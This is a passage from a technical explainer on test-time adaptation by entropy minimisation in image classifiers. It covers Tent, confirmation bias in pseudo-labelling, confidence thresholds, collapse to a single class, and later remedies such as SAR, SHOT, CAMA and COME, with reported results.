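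Wang and Wibisono's conclusion depends completely on an assumption they call mild, that the classifier starts out better than chance on the new data. Each of their label-free losses has the same value for w and −w, so a classifier that starts slightly worse than chance moves just as surely towards one that gives the opposite answer on every input.

### Tent, step by step

Tent adjusts a network through its normalisation layers. A network processes an image in many parallel channels, each holding the responses of one learned pattern detector. A normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a scale and adds a shift. Such networks normally store the means and standard deviations of their training data, which no longer fit when the images are foggy or grainy.

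Before adaptation, Tent discards the stored means and standard deviations. For each batch of test images it then does the following.

1. It passes the batch through the network, recomputing the mean and standard deviation of every channel from the batch itself.
2. It outputs its predictions.
3. It computes the average entropy of those predictions and takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.
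4. It moves to the next batch, keeping the new scales and shifts.

An update therefore affects only later batches, unless the system runs the same images again. An offline version goes through all the test images before making predictions.

Wang and colleagues restricted the updates because the parameters are the only remaining record of the training data, and changing many of them could make the model diverge from its training. Their tests supported this, since updating only the last layer helped at first and then did harm, and updating every parameter never beat the unadapted model. But the best choice depends on the shift. When they adapted a network trained on rendered 3D objects to real photographs, Tent cut the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, while updating every layer except the final classifier cut it to 39.6%. Niu and colleagues now list normalisation layers as one target among several,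 along with prompts, small add-on modules and the inputs themselves.

In 2020 these were strong results. On ImageNet-C, Tent's drop in error from 49.9% to 44.0% came on top of the gain from recomputing the statistics, and offline adaptation reached 42.3%. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the figures are averages at the heaviest level of corruption:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
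|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement came from recomputing the statistics, which involves neither entropy nor training. On CIFAR-10-C, recomputing them accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 points, and entropy minimisation added the other 3.0. On CIFAR-100-C, the two steps contributed 24.6 and 5.3 points. The entropy step removed 12% to 17% of the errors that remained after the first step, but comparing Tent with an unadapted model greatly overstates the effect of entropy minimisation.

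Hard pseudo-labels did worse than Tent in these tests. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2022) later compared several variants of pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation on a wide range of models, and reported consistent gains and better results than Tent.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether Tent merely fits the images it adapts on. They adapted the network on one set of unlabelled images and tested it on another of the same size. The error differed by less than 0.1 points from the error after adapting on the test images directly, so the new scales and shifts correct for the corruption in general. However, the changes in entropy and loss were only weakly related across CIFAR-100-C, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

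Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, test sets that other researchers made by repeating the original collection process, although models make more mistakes on them than on the original test sets. It also made a classifier of handwritten digits worse on house numbers. A method that trained on the unlabelled house numbers together with the labelled digits cut the error from 71.3% to 38.7%, so the house numbers did contain useful information. In the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwritten digits, one pass of Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

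### Adapting on images the model gets wrong

The link between confidence and accuracy suggests that Tent works because the model learns from its correct predictions, which act as good labels. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing the correct predictions.

They used ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, a random grain, at the third of five strengths, and split them into a set for adaptation and a set for testing. The unadapted model classified 45% of the images correctly. They made seven reduced copies of the adaptation set. The first left out every image the model had classified correctly. The other six left out every image whose true class was among the model's top 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 guesses, respectively. They then ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the test set every ten steps.

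With every image included, accuracy rose by 12.38 points. On the copy where every prediction was initially wrong, it rose by 10.50 points, 85% of the full gain. Even when the true class was never among the model's top ten guesses, it rose by 7.88 points.

The model was also more certain, on average, about the images that Press and colleagues removed. Those images had an average entropy of 1.85 nats, against 2.84 for the whole set, so the remaining images averaged about 3.65. In a separate test, the researchers removed images by entropy instead of correctness, and could drop many low-entropy images with little reduction in the accuracy gain.

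If Tent worked by supplying labels, the first reduced copy would have supplied only wrong ones, and accuracy should have fallen. Instead, accuracy rose by nearly as much as with full Tent, so supplying labels cannot explain the gain, at least for this kind of noise. The result also weakens the argument that entropy minimisation works because confident predictions are usually right, since the method kept most of its benefit without correct predictions.

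The experiment doesn't show that entropy minimisation can rescue every failing model. The model misclassified every picture in the reduced copy, but it classified about 45% of all the noisy pictures correctly, so it still represented many of them well. The digit classifier that Tent made worse started at 29% accuracy. Choosing which pictures to leave out also required the true labels, so the procedure is a diagnostic that can't be used in deployment.

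### Two phases of clustering

Press and colleagues explain the gain by looking at embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers the network computes for an image just before the final layer turns it into class scores. Images of the same kind usually have similar embeddings, so they form clusters. Tent doesn't change the final layer, so the boundaries between classes stay fixed and adaptation can only move the embeddings relative to them.

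On this account, the update from a misclassified fox image affects other images because it changes the scales and shifts applied to every image. If the change makes clusters generally tighter and better separated, another fox image near the edge of the correct cluster can move to the right side of the boundary, even if the first stays misclassified.

To test this, Press and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on three families of corrupted ImageNet pictures and tracked two measures on a subset of 16 classes. The Silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For each image, it is the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance to the image's own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. If those distances are 5 and 2, the score is 0.6. Shift distance is the average distance between each cluster's centre and the average embedding of its matched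 class on clean ImageNet pictures.

Adaptation had two phases. In the first, accuracy rose as the clusters became more distinct and stayed close to the clean class averages. Accuracy rose more on datasets whose clusters improved more (correlation 0.70). In the second phase, accuracy fell as the clusters drifted away from those averages, and it fell more when they drifted further (correlation −0.79). The length of the first phase varied with the data.

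The clusters became more distinct in over 98% of cases in both phases, so tighter clusters do not show that adaptation is still helping. The drift distinguishes the phases, but measuring it requires images from the training distribution, which a deployed system usually doesn't have.

Press and colleagues compare this process to expectation-maximisation, a standard clustering algorithm that assigns each point to a cluster, moves the cluster centres to fit their points, and repeats. In entropy minimisation, the model's predictions assign the images to clusters and the gradient step adjusts the model to fit those assignments. The trained model provides the starting centres. In a simulation with artificial points, good starting centres led to the right clusters. With shifted centres, the clusters looked good at first but ended up mixing points from different classes. Press and colleagues recognise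 that the comparison is loose, because the points stay still in ordinary clustering, whereas in entropy minimisation they move too.

If this account is right, adaptation should change few predictions when a dataset's images are already well clustered and many when they are badly clustered. Press and colleagues counted the changed predictions, giving more weight to those that had been confident, to estimate a model's accuracy without labels for the new data. Over 23 ImageNet-scale datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for the best rival method. On corrupted CIFAR-10, however, at most about five predictions changed per dataset and the method did not work well, so the evidence for the account comes mostly from ImageNet-scale data.

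### Clusters that merge before adaptation

According to Press and colleagues, the damage comes late, after the clusters have drifted. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, agree that entropy minimisation tightens clusters, but find that the damage can begin earlier. Before any adaptation, a distribution shift can push the clusters of two classes together, leaving part of one class on the wrong side of the boundary. Similar images receive similar gradients, so adaptation then tightens the merged group instead of separating the two classes.

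A network trained to tell tumours from normal tissue on microscope images from one hospital was adapted to images from others, where about half the images showed tumours. For one hospital, adaptation reduced the share of images the network classified as normal from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true share. For another, it raised that share from 85.0% to 100%. Adaptation also worsened an initial bias on ImageNet pictures with heavy fog, where the share classified as geysers rose from 25.5% to 99.3%, although the true share was 0.2%.

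These comparisons support the idea that the starting point decides the outcome, but they cover only a handful of shifts. They also come from networks with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image. These networks store no training statistics, so they cannot benefit from replacing them, the step that produced most of Tent's gain on CIFAR.

Kang and Guo find a related problem in models like CLIP, which compare pictures with text. Corruption makes the embeddings of different pictures more alike, and if they become similar enough, every picture in a batch has the same top class. Each step on the logits then does harm, because it strengthens that shared answer. They prove that the class's average probability is at least e^−L, where L is the batch's average entropy. Lowering the average entropy to 0.1 nats would therefore give that class an average probability of at least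 90%, whatever the pictures show.

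## Confirmation bias: training on one's own mistakes

Nielen and colleagues found that a distribution shift can leave a group of tumour images on the normal side of the decision boundary. Each entropy update then pushes those images further into the wrong class. Researchers in semi-supervised learning had met this problem years earlier with pseudo-labels and call it confirmation bias.

### What the term means

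Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. The model trains on its wrong answers as though they were correct, which makes it more confident in them and harder to correct. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, also uses the name "self-poisoning" for this problem.

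In psychology, confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for or favour evidence that supports what they already believe. A self-trained model uses its own earlier outputs as labels, so the labels support its predictions whether those are right or wrong, without the model weighing any evidence.

Errors in pseudo-labels depend on the model's parameters and occur on the inputs that are hard for that particular model. Ordinary label noise comes from outside the model, for example from careless annotators. It exists before training starts and stays the same as the model changes.

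Confirmation bias is a process that may or may not lead to collapse. A classifier can keep hundreds of wrong pseudo-labels throughout training and still finish more accurate than it started.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

The harm depends on both how many errors there are and how they are distributed. Suppose 1,000 unlabelled photographs show 500 cats and 500 dogs, and a classifier pseudo-labels 700 of them correctly.

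If the 300 errors are random, about 30% of the labels are wrong for every kind of cat and every kind of dog. No general feature of the photographs predicts the errors, so a new classifier that trains on these labels and can't memorise individual photographs minimises its loss by giving the correct class a probability of 0.7 on every photograph. Its top answer is then right for all 1,000 photographs.

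Now suppose the 300 errors are all small white dogs that the first classifier labelled as cats. The new classifier can learn this mistake as easily as anything else about the animals. It answers "cat" for every small white dog, with a probability close to 1, and is right 700 times overall.

| | Errors scattered at random | Errors all small white dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels that are correct | 70% | 70% |
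| Lowest average training loss | 0.61 nats | about 0 |
| New classifier's agreement with the pseudo-labels | 70% | 100% |
| New classifier's accuracy | 100% | 70% |

Someone without true labels can see only the training loss and the agreement with the pseudo-labels, and both look better when the errors are concentrated.

Random label errors average out only if the correct class remains the most common label for each kind of input and the network does not memorise individual examples. Large networks can memorise them if they train for long enough.

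Real pseudo-label errors tend to be concentrated, because a network gives similar scores to similar inputs. The foggy pictures that a classifier mistook for geysers are an example. The equivalent in a language model is when most of its sampled attempts give the same wrong answer.

### The feedback loop

Take one small white dog for which the classifier gives cat 0.55 and dog 0.45. Training on hard pseudo-labels repeats four steps.

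1. The classifier predicts. Its top class is cat.
2. The pseudo-label becomes (1, 0), which discards the classifier's doubt.
3. A gradient step of size 0.5 on the logits raises the score for cat and lowers the score for dog.
4. The classifier predicts again, now with cat at 0.66. The pseudo-label is the same, and the next round begins.

The probability of cat then rises to 0.73, 0.78 and, after ten rounds, 0.91. At the start, one step of the same size towards the true label would have changed the answer to dog, but after ten rounds it takes three. In a real network, the same updates also raise the probability of cat for other small white dogs, including some that the classifier had labelled correctly.

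Soft pseudo-labels slow this loop, but the probability of cat still rises if the training includes an entropy penalty.

### Measuring the bias and reducing it

Arazo and colleagues tested pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100. They kept the true labels of 500 or 4,000 training images and hid the rest. They first trained a 13-layer network on the labelled images for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then trained it on all the images for 400 epochs, replacing the soft pseudo-labels with the network's latest predictions after each epoch. The loss included an entropy penalty and another that discouraged the network from putting every image in one class.

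They then added two remedies. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target (0.7, 0.3). This makes the network less confident and usually better calibrated. The other remedy puts at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. With only 500 labels, an ordinary batch contains about one of them.

| Validation error | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
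|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-labels only | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, even the unprotected method was useful compared with supervised training on those labels alone, which gave a test error of 19.26%. With 500 labels, supervised training gave 43.64%, so the unprotected method probably made the model worse. The comparison is rough because the supervised runs used more augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) and a different set of test images.

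Guaranteeing at least 16 examples with true labels in each batch cut the error by 17 percentage points when there were 500 labels in total, but by only half a point when there were 4,000. Raising the minimum to 64 increased the error with 500 labels from 13.68% to 19.40%.

Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was about the images it got wrong. This certainty rose sharply when they trained without mixup or the minimum share of true labels. Each of the two kept it lower, but with 500 labels, training converged only when they were combined.

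The remedies were less reliable on other networks. With both in place and 500 labels, WR-28, a small residual network, had an error of 29.50%, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut the error to 14.14% at a rate of 0.1 but left it at 30.56% at a rate of 0.3. Adding random colour changes to the lower rate gave 10.94%. Choosing between these settings requires a labelled validation set. With 250 labels, the final recipe reached a test error of 9.37% on the 13-layer network and 24.81% on WR-28.

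All of these runs used soft pseudo-labels, so they don't isolate the effect of softness. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) compares soft and hard labels directly, using a teacher network to label images for a student network that then becomes the next teacher. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's accuracy was 83.66%, and students reached 85.15% with hard labels and 86.85% with soft ones. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher's accuracy was only 63.9%, students fell to 59.24% with hard labels and 62.24% with soft ones. Soft labels reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't prevent it, even though the scores are the best of three rounds. Starting each student from the weights of an earlier model, instead of from scratch, raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 65.86%.

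### Confidence thresholds

The confidence threshold in self-training is also a defence against confirmation bias. In *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), the network first classifies a lightly changed copy of a picture, flipped or shifted by a few pixels. If the probability of the top class reaches the threshold of 0.95, that class becomes a hard label, and the network learns to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy. With 250 true labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error of 5.07%, compared with 49.78% for plain pseudo-labelling.

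They varied the threshold on one set of 250 labels and, at the end of training, checked the accepted pseudo-labels against the hidden true labels.

| Threshold | Pseudo-labels accepted | Accepted labels that were wrong | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Higher thresholds gave more accurate labels, but confident errors remained. At a threshold of 0.99, a calibrated model would be wrong at most 1% of the time, but this one was wrong about twice as often. The stricter threshold also excluded more images without lowering the test error, although each row is a single run and the last two are close.

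Nearly every image passes a threshold of 0.95 by the end of training. The threshold therefore works mostly by delaying uncertain labels until the network has learned from the easier ones, which Sohn and colleagues suggest produces a natural curriculum. The method also depends on the distorted copies. When Sohn and colleagues trained on lightly changed copies instead, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

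A confidence threshold can make the remaining errors more concentrated. Suppose a threshold of 0.95 removes 200 of the 300 errors in the earlier example. The other 100 are all the dogs of one breed, which the classifier labels as cats with confidence 0.98. If 500 correct labels also pass, the share of wrong labels falls from 30% to 17%, but every label for that breed is still wrong. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes thresholds as successful in practice but justified only by heuristics.

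A threshold can also reject the labels the model most needs. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a threshold of 0.95 selected reliable labels, but mostly for visually distinctive skies and less often for ambiguous mixtures of cloud, and the extra labels brought little improvement. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the same effect halfway through a FixMatch run on CIFAR-100. For each image, they divided the distance to the centre of its true class by the distance to the nearest other class, so a ratio of 1 marks the boundary between them. Accepted images averaged 0.565 and rejected ones 1.006.

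Accepting more images didn't solve this. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 in FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch with a separate threshold for each class, raised accuracy on images near the boundary only from 33.28% to 34.15%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, and the loss on the boundary images rose from 5.01 to 6.58, so the model had become more confident in its mistakes there. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) instead changes the measure of reliability, selecting pseudo-labels using both the top probability and how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

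### Fewer true labels, worse pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labels get worse with fewer true labels, sometimes abruptly. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained FlexMatch on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch reached 94.86% accuracy with 40 labels and 59.06% with 10.

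With few labels, the initial classifier makes more mistakes and has less correct information to fix them later. In the crescent experiment, most of the correction happened in the first 25 of 200 training steps. Wen and colleagues then supplied better pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering the points, for a short period at different stages of training. These helped most at the very beginning.

The choice of images to label also matters. With one label per class on CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues got a median accuracy of 78% from the most typical examples of each class and 10% from the least typical. With ten labels, Wen and colleagues raised accuracy from 58% to 77% by selecting which images to label instead of choosing them at random, and to 83% by also improving the early pseudo-labels. These are averages of three runs, and accuracy with randomly chosen images varied by 13 points between runs.

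The number of classes has a similar effect. In *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) kept true labels for 15% of a set of bird photographs. When they increased the number of species from 10 to 200, FixMatch's accuracy dropped rapidly, along with the accuracy of its pseudo-labels. They recommended starting from a network already trained on a large image collection, which has since become common.

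Newer methods have reduced the problem without removing it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues started from pre-trained networks and tested several methods on CIFAR-100:

| Error on CIFAR-100 | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, fixed threshold | 53.19% | 31.55% |
| FlexMatch, threshold set per class | 42.68% | 27.08% |
| FreeMatch, threshold adapts during training | 38.08% | 21.44% |

Their November 2026 paper still calls confirmation bias one of the central challenges of semi-supervised learning.

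### Correcting the teacher

In ordinary teacher-student training, the teacher stays fixed while the student learns, so nothing corrects the teacher's mistakes within a round. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) updates the teacher using the student's results.

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled images.
2. The student takes one gradient step towards those labels.
3. The updated student classifies a batch of images with true labels.
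4. The teacher changes its parameters so that its pseudo-labels would have led to a lower loss in step 3.

If the teacher labels small white dogs as cats and this makes the student worse at recognising labelled dogs, the teacher becomes less likely to label them that way. This correction works only if the mistake raises the student's loss on the labelled images, which may not happen if none of them resembles a small white dog.

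Pham and colleagues demonstrated the idea on two crescents containing 2,000 points, six of them labelled. Supervised training fitted the six labels but didn't separate the crescents. A student trained on the resulting pseudo-labels misclassified half the points, including some of the labelled ones. Using the corrected teacher led to the right boundary in most trials.

With labels for 10% of ImageNet, Meta Pseudo Labels reached 73.89% accuracy, compared with 68.07% for UDA, a semi-supervised method also used to train its teacher. Supervised training with every label reached 76.89%. A much larger network trained with Meta Pseudo Labels and 300 million extra unlabelled images reached 90.2% on the full ImageNet task, 1.6 points above the previous record.

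Later work has kept the feedback but found that it isn't enough. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that learning to correct pseudo-labels in this way fails to improve methods with adaptive thresholds, and sometimes makes them worse. Their own method adds a small network that corrects rejected labels and predicts which corrections are worth using. It lowered the error in all 30 combinations of method and dataset they tried, by 1.49 points on average. Returning the selected images with their original pseudo-labels was worse than discarding them, and for one recent method, RegMixMatch, it raised the error from 39.55% to 44.51%.

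The check on each correction uses both the true labels and the model's high-confidence pseudo-labels, so confident, concentrated errors can enter the check too.

### Bias that exists before adaptation

A deployed model usually has no true labels to add to its batches or to correct a teacher with. Nielen and colleagues trace the failure to a skew in the predictions that exists before the first update, and they correct that skew.

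Their remedy gives each predicted class an equal say in the update. For a batch of B images and K classes, they minimise

L = (1/B) Σ_x H(x) / (K · P(ŷ(x)))

where H(x) is the entropy of the prediction for image x, and P(ŷ(x)) is the share of recent predictions that went to the same class. If 85% of predictions are "normal" and 15% are "tumour", each "normal" prediction gets a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" prediction a weight of 3.33. A running average over batches estimates the shares, because a batch of 64 images can't represent 1,000 classes.

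Nielen and colleagues tested this on two kinds of network and four collections of medical images, covering tissue slides, mammograms and brain scans. They adapted the networks on 80% of the images from a new source and tested them on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, which is 50% for a two-class model that always gives the same answer.

| Gain in balanced accuracy over no adaptation, in points | ResNet | Vision transformer |
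|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ROID, the best rival on average | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Reweighted entropy | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Despite its small average gain, Tent sometimes failed completely. On the slides from five hospitals, its accuracy fell to about 50% for a substantial fraction of the pairs of training and test hospitals, while the reweighted method did not collapse on any pair. With the ResNet, average accuracy on these slides was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with reweighting.

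These results support the claim that an initial skew in the predictions causes much of the damage, since correcting that skew alone prevented the collapses. However, the largest gains came from the hospital slides, where the two classes are equally common. The weights depend only on the predictions, so reweighting treats a class that the model predicts too rarely the same as one that is truly rare. On the brain scans, the smallest and most unbalanced collection, reweighting raised the ResNet's accuracy from 42.9% to 44.0% but lowered the transformer's from 37.2% to 36.5%. Nielen and colleagues attribute the weak result to a poor starting model, which had little training data.

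The method can also fail when the images arrive sorted by class, because recent predictions then poorly represent the whole collection. On ImageNet-C in that order, the transformer reached 42.2% with the default running average and 56.2% with a slower one, while Tent reached 53.0%.

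## Ways to lower entropy without getting better

Nielen and colleagues' reweighting changes how much each prediction counts, but the training still lowers entropy, and a worthless model can have zero entropy. Suppose a classifier is given 100 photographs, each of a cat or a dog. If it assigns probability 1 to "cat" every time, it has zero entropy, the lowest possible. So does an equally certain classifier that gets every photograph right, or one that gets every photograph wrong. There are 2^100 ways to label the photographs with complete certainty, all with zero entropy, and only one is correct.

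Adaptation starts from a trained model and takes small steps, so the dangerous low-entropy solutions are the ones those steps can reach. *ZeroSiam* describes two such shortcuts: making all the logits larger, and shifting all the predictions towards one class.

### Larger logits

For the photograph with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), multiplying the logits by ten lowers the entropy from 0.90 nats to 0.008, but the answer is still "cat". Tent can do something close to this for all images at once by raising the scales in a normalisation layer near the end of the network.

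If scaling up the logits changed nothing else, only calibration would suffer, but *ZeroSiam* argues that accuracy suffers too. The gap between an image's two highest logits, divided by how fast that gap changes when the image changes slightly, indicates how far the image is from getting a different answer. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both quantities by ten, so the image is no further from a different answer than before. But the same update also changes parameters that other images use, and for them the change is noise. In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell to zero in every network trained only to lengthen its logit vectors.

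That test shows that unchecked growth can destroy a model, but not how much that growth hurts Tent. An experiment on COME, a method described below, gives a better estimate. Holding the length of the logits fixed raised Tent's average accuracy by eight points.

### One class takes over

Suppose "cat" is the top class for every prediction in a batch with mean entropy L. Kang and Guo's lower bound on the average probability of "cat" is then e^−L, which has a two-step proof.

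1. The entropy of a prediction is a weighted average of the losses −log p_k, and the top class has the smallest of these losses. An average can't be smaller than its smallest member, so H ≥ −log p_top, which means p_top ≥ e^−H.
2. The curve e^−x bends upwards, so the average of e^−H over the batch is at least e raised to minus the average H (Jensen's inequality).

Together, for a batch of B images,

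p̄_cat ≥ (1/B) Σ_i e^−H_i ≥ e^−L

For two photographs with predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the mean entropy L is 0.505 nats. The bound implies that the average probability of cat is at least 0.60, and the actual average is 0.79. The guaranteed minimum rises from 0.37 at a mean entropy of 1 nat to 0.61 at 0.5 nats and 0.99 at 0.01 nats, whatever the photographs show.

Kang and Guo tested Tent on seven models that match pictures with text, using CIFAR-10-C, where each class makes up a tenth of the images. They counted a run as collapsed when one class received more than half the predictions. Six of the models collapsed on at least one corruption. In those runs, the most-predicted class received 61% to 96% of the predictions on average, depending on the model. For EVA-CLIP, accuracy on the affected corruptions fell from 73.8% to 44.2%.

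The proof that corruption can produce the shared top class requires the embeddings to lie very close to one direction. With heavy noise, the average cosine similarity between CLIP's image embeddings rose from 0.79 to 0.92. Even then, a typical embedding lies at a distance of about 0.29 from the common direction, so the proof would apply only if the leading class beat every other by more than 0.57 in cosine similarity. The theorem describes a limiting case, so the measured collapses are stronger evidence.

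### Small batches, sorted streams and weak models

Tent's first tests used large, shuffled batches with one kind of corruption at a time. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, examined what happens without those conditions. The channel statistics that Tent recomputes for each batch become unreliable when batches are small, dominated by one class or mixed in corruption type. A single image gives a poor estimate, a batch of one class gives statistics biased towards that class, and a batch that mixes fog with noise gives an average that suits neither.

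Networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable in all three situations, but they could still collapse. Tent worked well on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation when the pictures had random noise at the third of five strengths. At the fifth, the network drifted towards giving every picture the same class. The gradient grew suddenly as the collapse began, then shrank almost to zero. The entropy gradient vanishes when a prediction is completely certain, so a collapsed model has almost no gradient to move it out of that state.

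Niu and colleagues concluded that a few images with large gradients were doing the damage. Their method, SAR, skips images with high entropy and changes the objective for the rest:

min_Θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} E(x; Θ + ε)

Here E is the entropy for image x, Θ is the set of adapted parameters, and ε is a small change to them of length at most ρ. The method first finds the small change that raises the entropy most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This favours flat regions, where a bad update does little harm. The method needs a second pass through the network, and SAR took 382 seconds on 50,000 images, compared with 193 for Tent.

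A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), reports that skipping images and seeking flat regions together prevented failures in all but a few cases. On a vision transformer, snow and frost still caused failures when the images arrived sorted by class, and frost also did when they arrived one at a time. In those cases, only resetting the model to its original parameters helped. Such failures are hard to rule out because SAR changes which updates the model takes, but a constant answer still has the lowest possible entropy.

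Models that start out weak are more vulnerable because entropy minimisation strengthens their top answers, and more of those answers are wrong. *ZeroSiam* reports results for a small vision transformer that classified only 1.8% of heavily noisy ImageNet images correctly before adaptation. When the images were sorted by class, Tent reduced its accuracy to 0.3%. DeYO, a later method that adapts only to images it rates as reliable, reduced it to 0.1%. A model that gave every image the same answer would also score 0.1%, since the 1,000 classes are equally common.

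### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

Models with low entropy can differ greatly in accuracy even when none has collapsed. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on images with heavy zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed.

| Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 0.244 | 37.5% |
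| 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 0.249 | 32.9% |

The runs' entropies differ by 0.008 and their accuracies by 12 points. Someone without labels who chose the run with the lowest entropy would get 34.6% accuracy, while another run reached 45.1%. Each run moved the parameters about 0.9 from their starting point, and the endpoints were on average about 0.5 apart.

This is underspecification. Training can reach several solutions of different quality, and the objective and the data do not determine which. The experiment covers one method, one corruption and the hardest batch size, so the spread may be smaller in other settings.

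Shamsi and colleagues respond by adapting several copies of the normalisation parameters at once, adding a term that pushes the copies apart, and averaging their predictions. They report gains of 2 to 3 points at batch size one and 3 to 4 points on mixed corruptions. Averaging reduces dependence on any single run, but each copy requires extra computation, and averaging does not identify the best copy.

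### Rewarding diversity across the batch

A direct way to rule out the constant answer is to require varied predictions. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, do this in a method called SHOT. It keeps the final classifier layer fixed and trains the rest of the network on unlabelled images from the new source. The main part of the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i) + Σ_k p̂_k log p̂_k

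where p̂ is the average prediction over all N images. The added term is minus the entropy of that average, so it is lowest when the model uses every class equally often. With two classes, a constant answer scores 0, and a certain classifier that splits the images evenly scores −log 2, or −0.69. On Office-Home, the full method reached 71.8%, against 67.6% for the best earlier method, which had access to the original training data.

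The term equals, up to a constant, a penalty on the divergence between the model's class shares and equal shares, so it is wrong whenever the classes really are unbalanced. If 90 of 100 photographs show cats and 10 show dogs, a classifier that is certain and always right scores −0.33. If it changes its answer to "dog" for 40 of the cats, its score improves to −0.69 while its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

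A balanced set of predictions can also be entirely wrong, since swapping "cat" and "dog" on every photograph leaves the loss unchanged. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that images may be matched to the wrong class. In their example, the model predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for an image of the second class, and the loss may push this to certainty in the first. They therefore add pseudo-labels, computing an average embedding for each class, weighted by the predictions, and labelling each image by the nearest average. This uses the grouping of the images as well as the individual predictions, but the first averages still depend on the model's own predictions.

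In online adaptation, the average prediction has to come from one batch, which is too small when there are many classes. Kang and Guo point out that the loss also gives no protection when all the predictions are alike, the case that leads most directly to collapse. The loss is minus the average divergence of each prediction from the batch average, so when the predictions are alike its two terms cancel, and it is zero whether the shared prediction is uncertain or confident.

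Their own method, CAMA, adds a penalty λ KL(p̄ ‖ π) to the mean entropy. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the batch's average prediction, p̄, and an estimate of the true class shares, π. They estimate π from how the model ranks the classes on the first few batches, before any adaptation. They prove that if every input gets the same prediction and λ is above 1, the prediction that minimises this objective gives every class some probability. On CIFAR-10-C, CAMA reached 79.46% accuracy, and 79.55% when it used the true class shares instead of the estimate.

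That close match is weak evidence about unbalanced data. The classes in CIFAR-10-C are equally common, and CAMA's formula flattens the estimate so heavily that, with ten or more classes, no class's target can exceed another's by more than about 17%. On a stream that is 90% cats, the target would still give every class a nearly equal share.

### Limiting how confident the model can become

COME, from Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, leaves the class shares alone and limits confidence on each image. It adds an extra outcome to every prediction, which stands for "I do not know". With S = Σ_j exp(z_j) and K classes, the belief in class k and the uncertainty u are

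b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1) / S and u = K / S

and they add up to 1. For the photograph, the exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so S is 10. The beliefs are 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0 for fox, and the uncertainty is 0.3. COME minimises the entropy of these four numbers, so the loss can fall through a move towards "I do not know" as well as towards a class.

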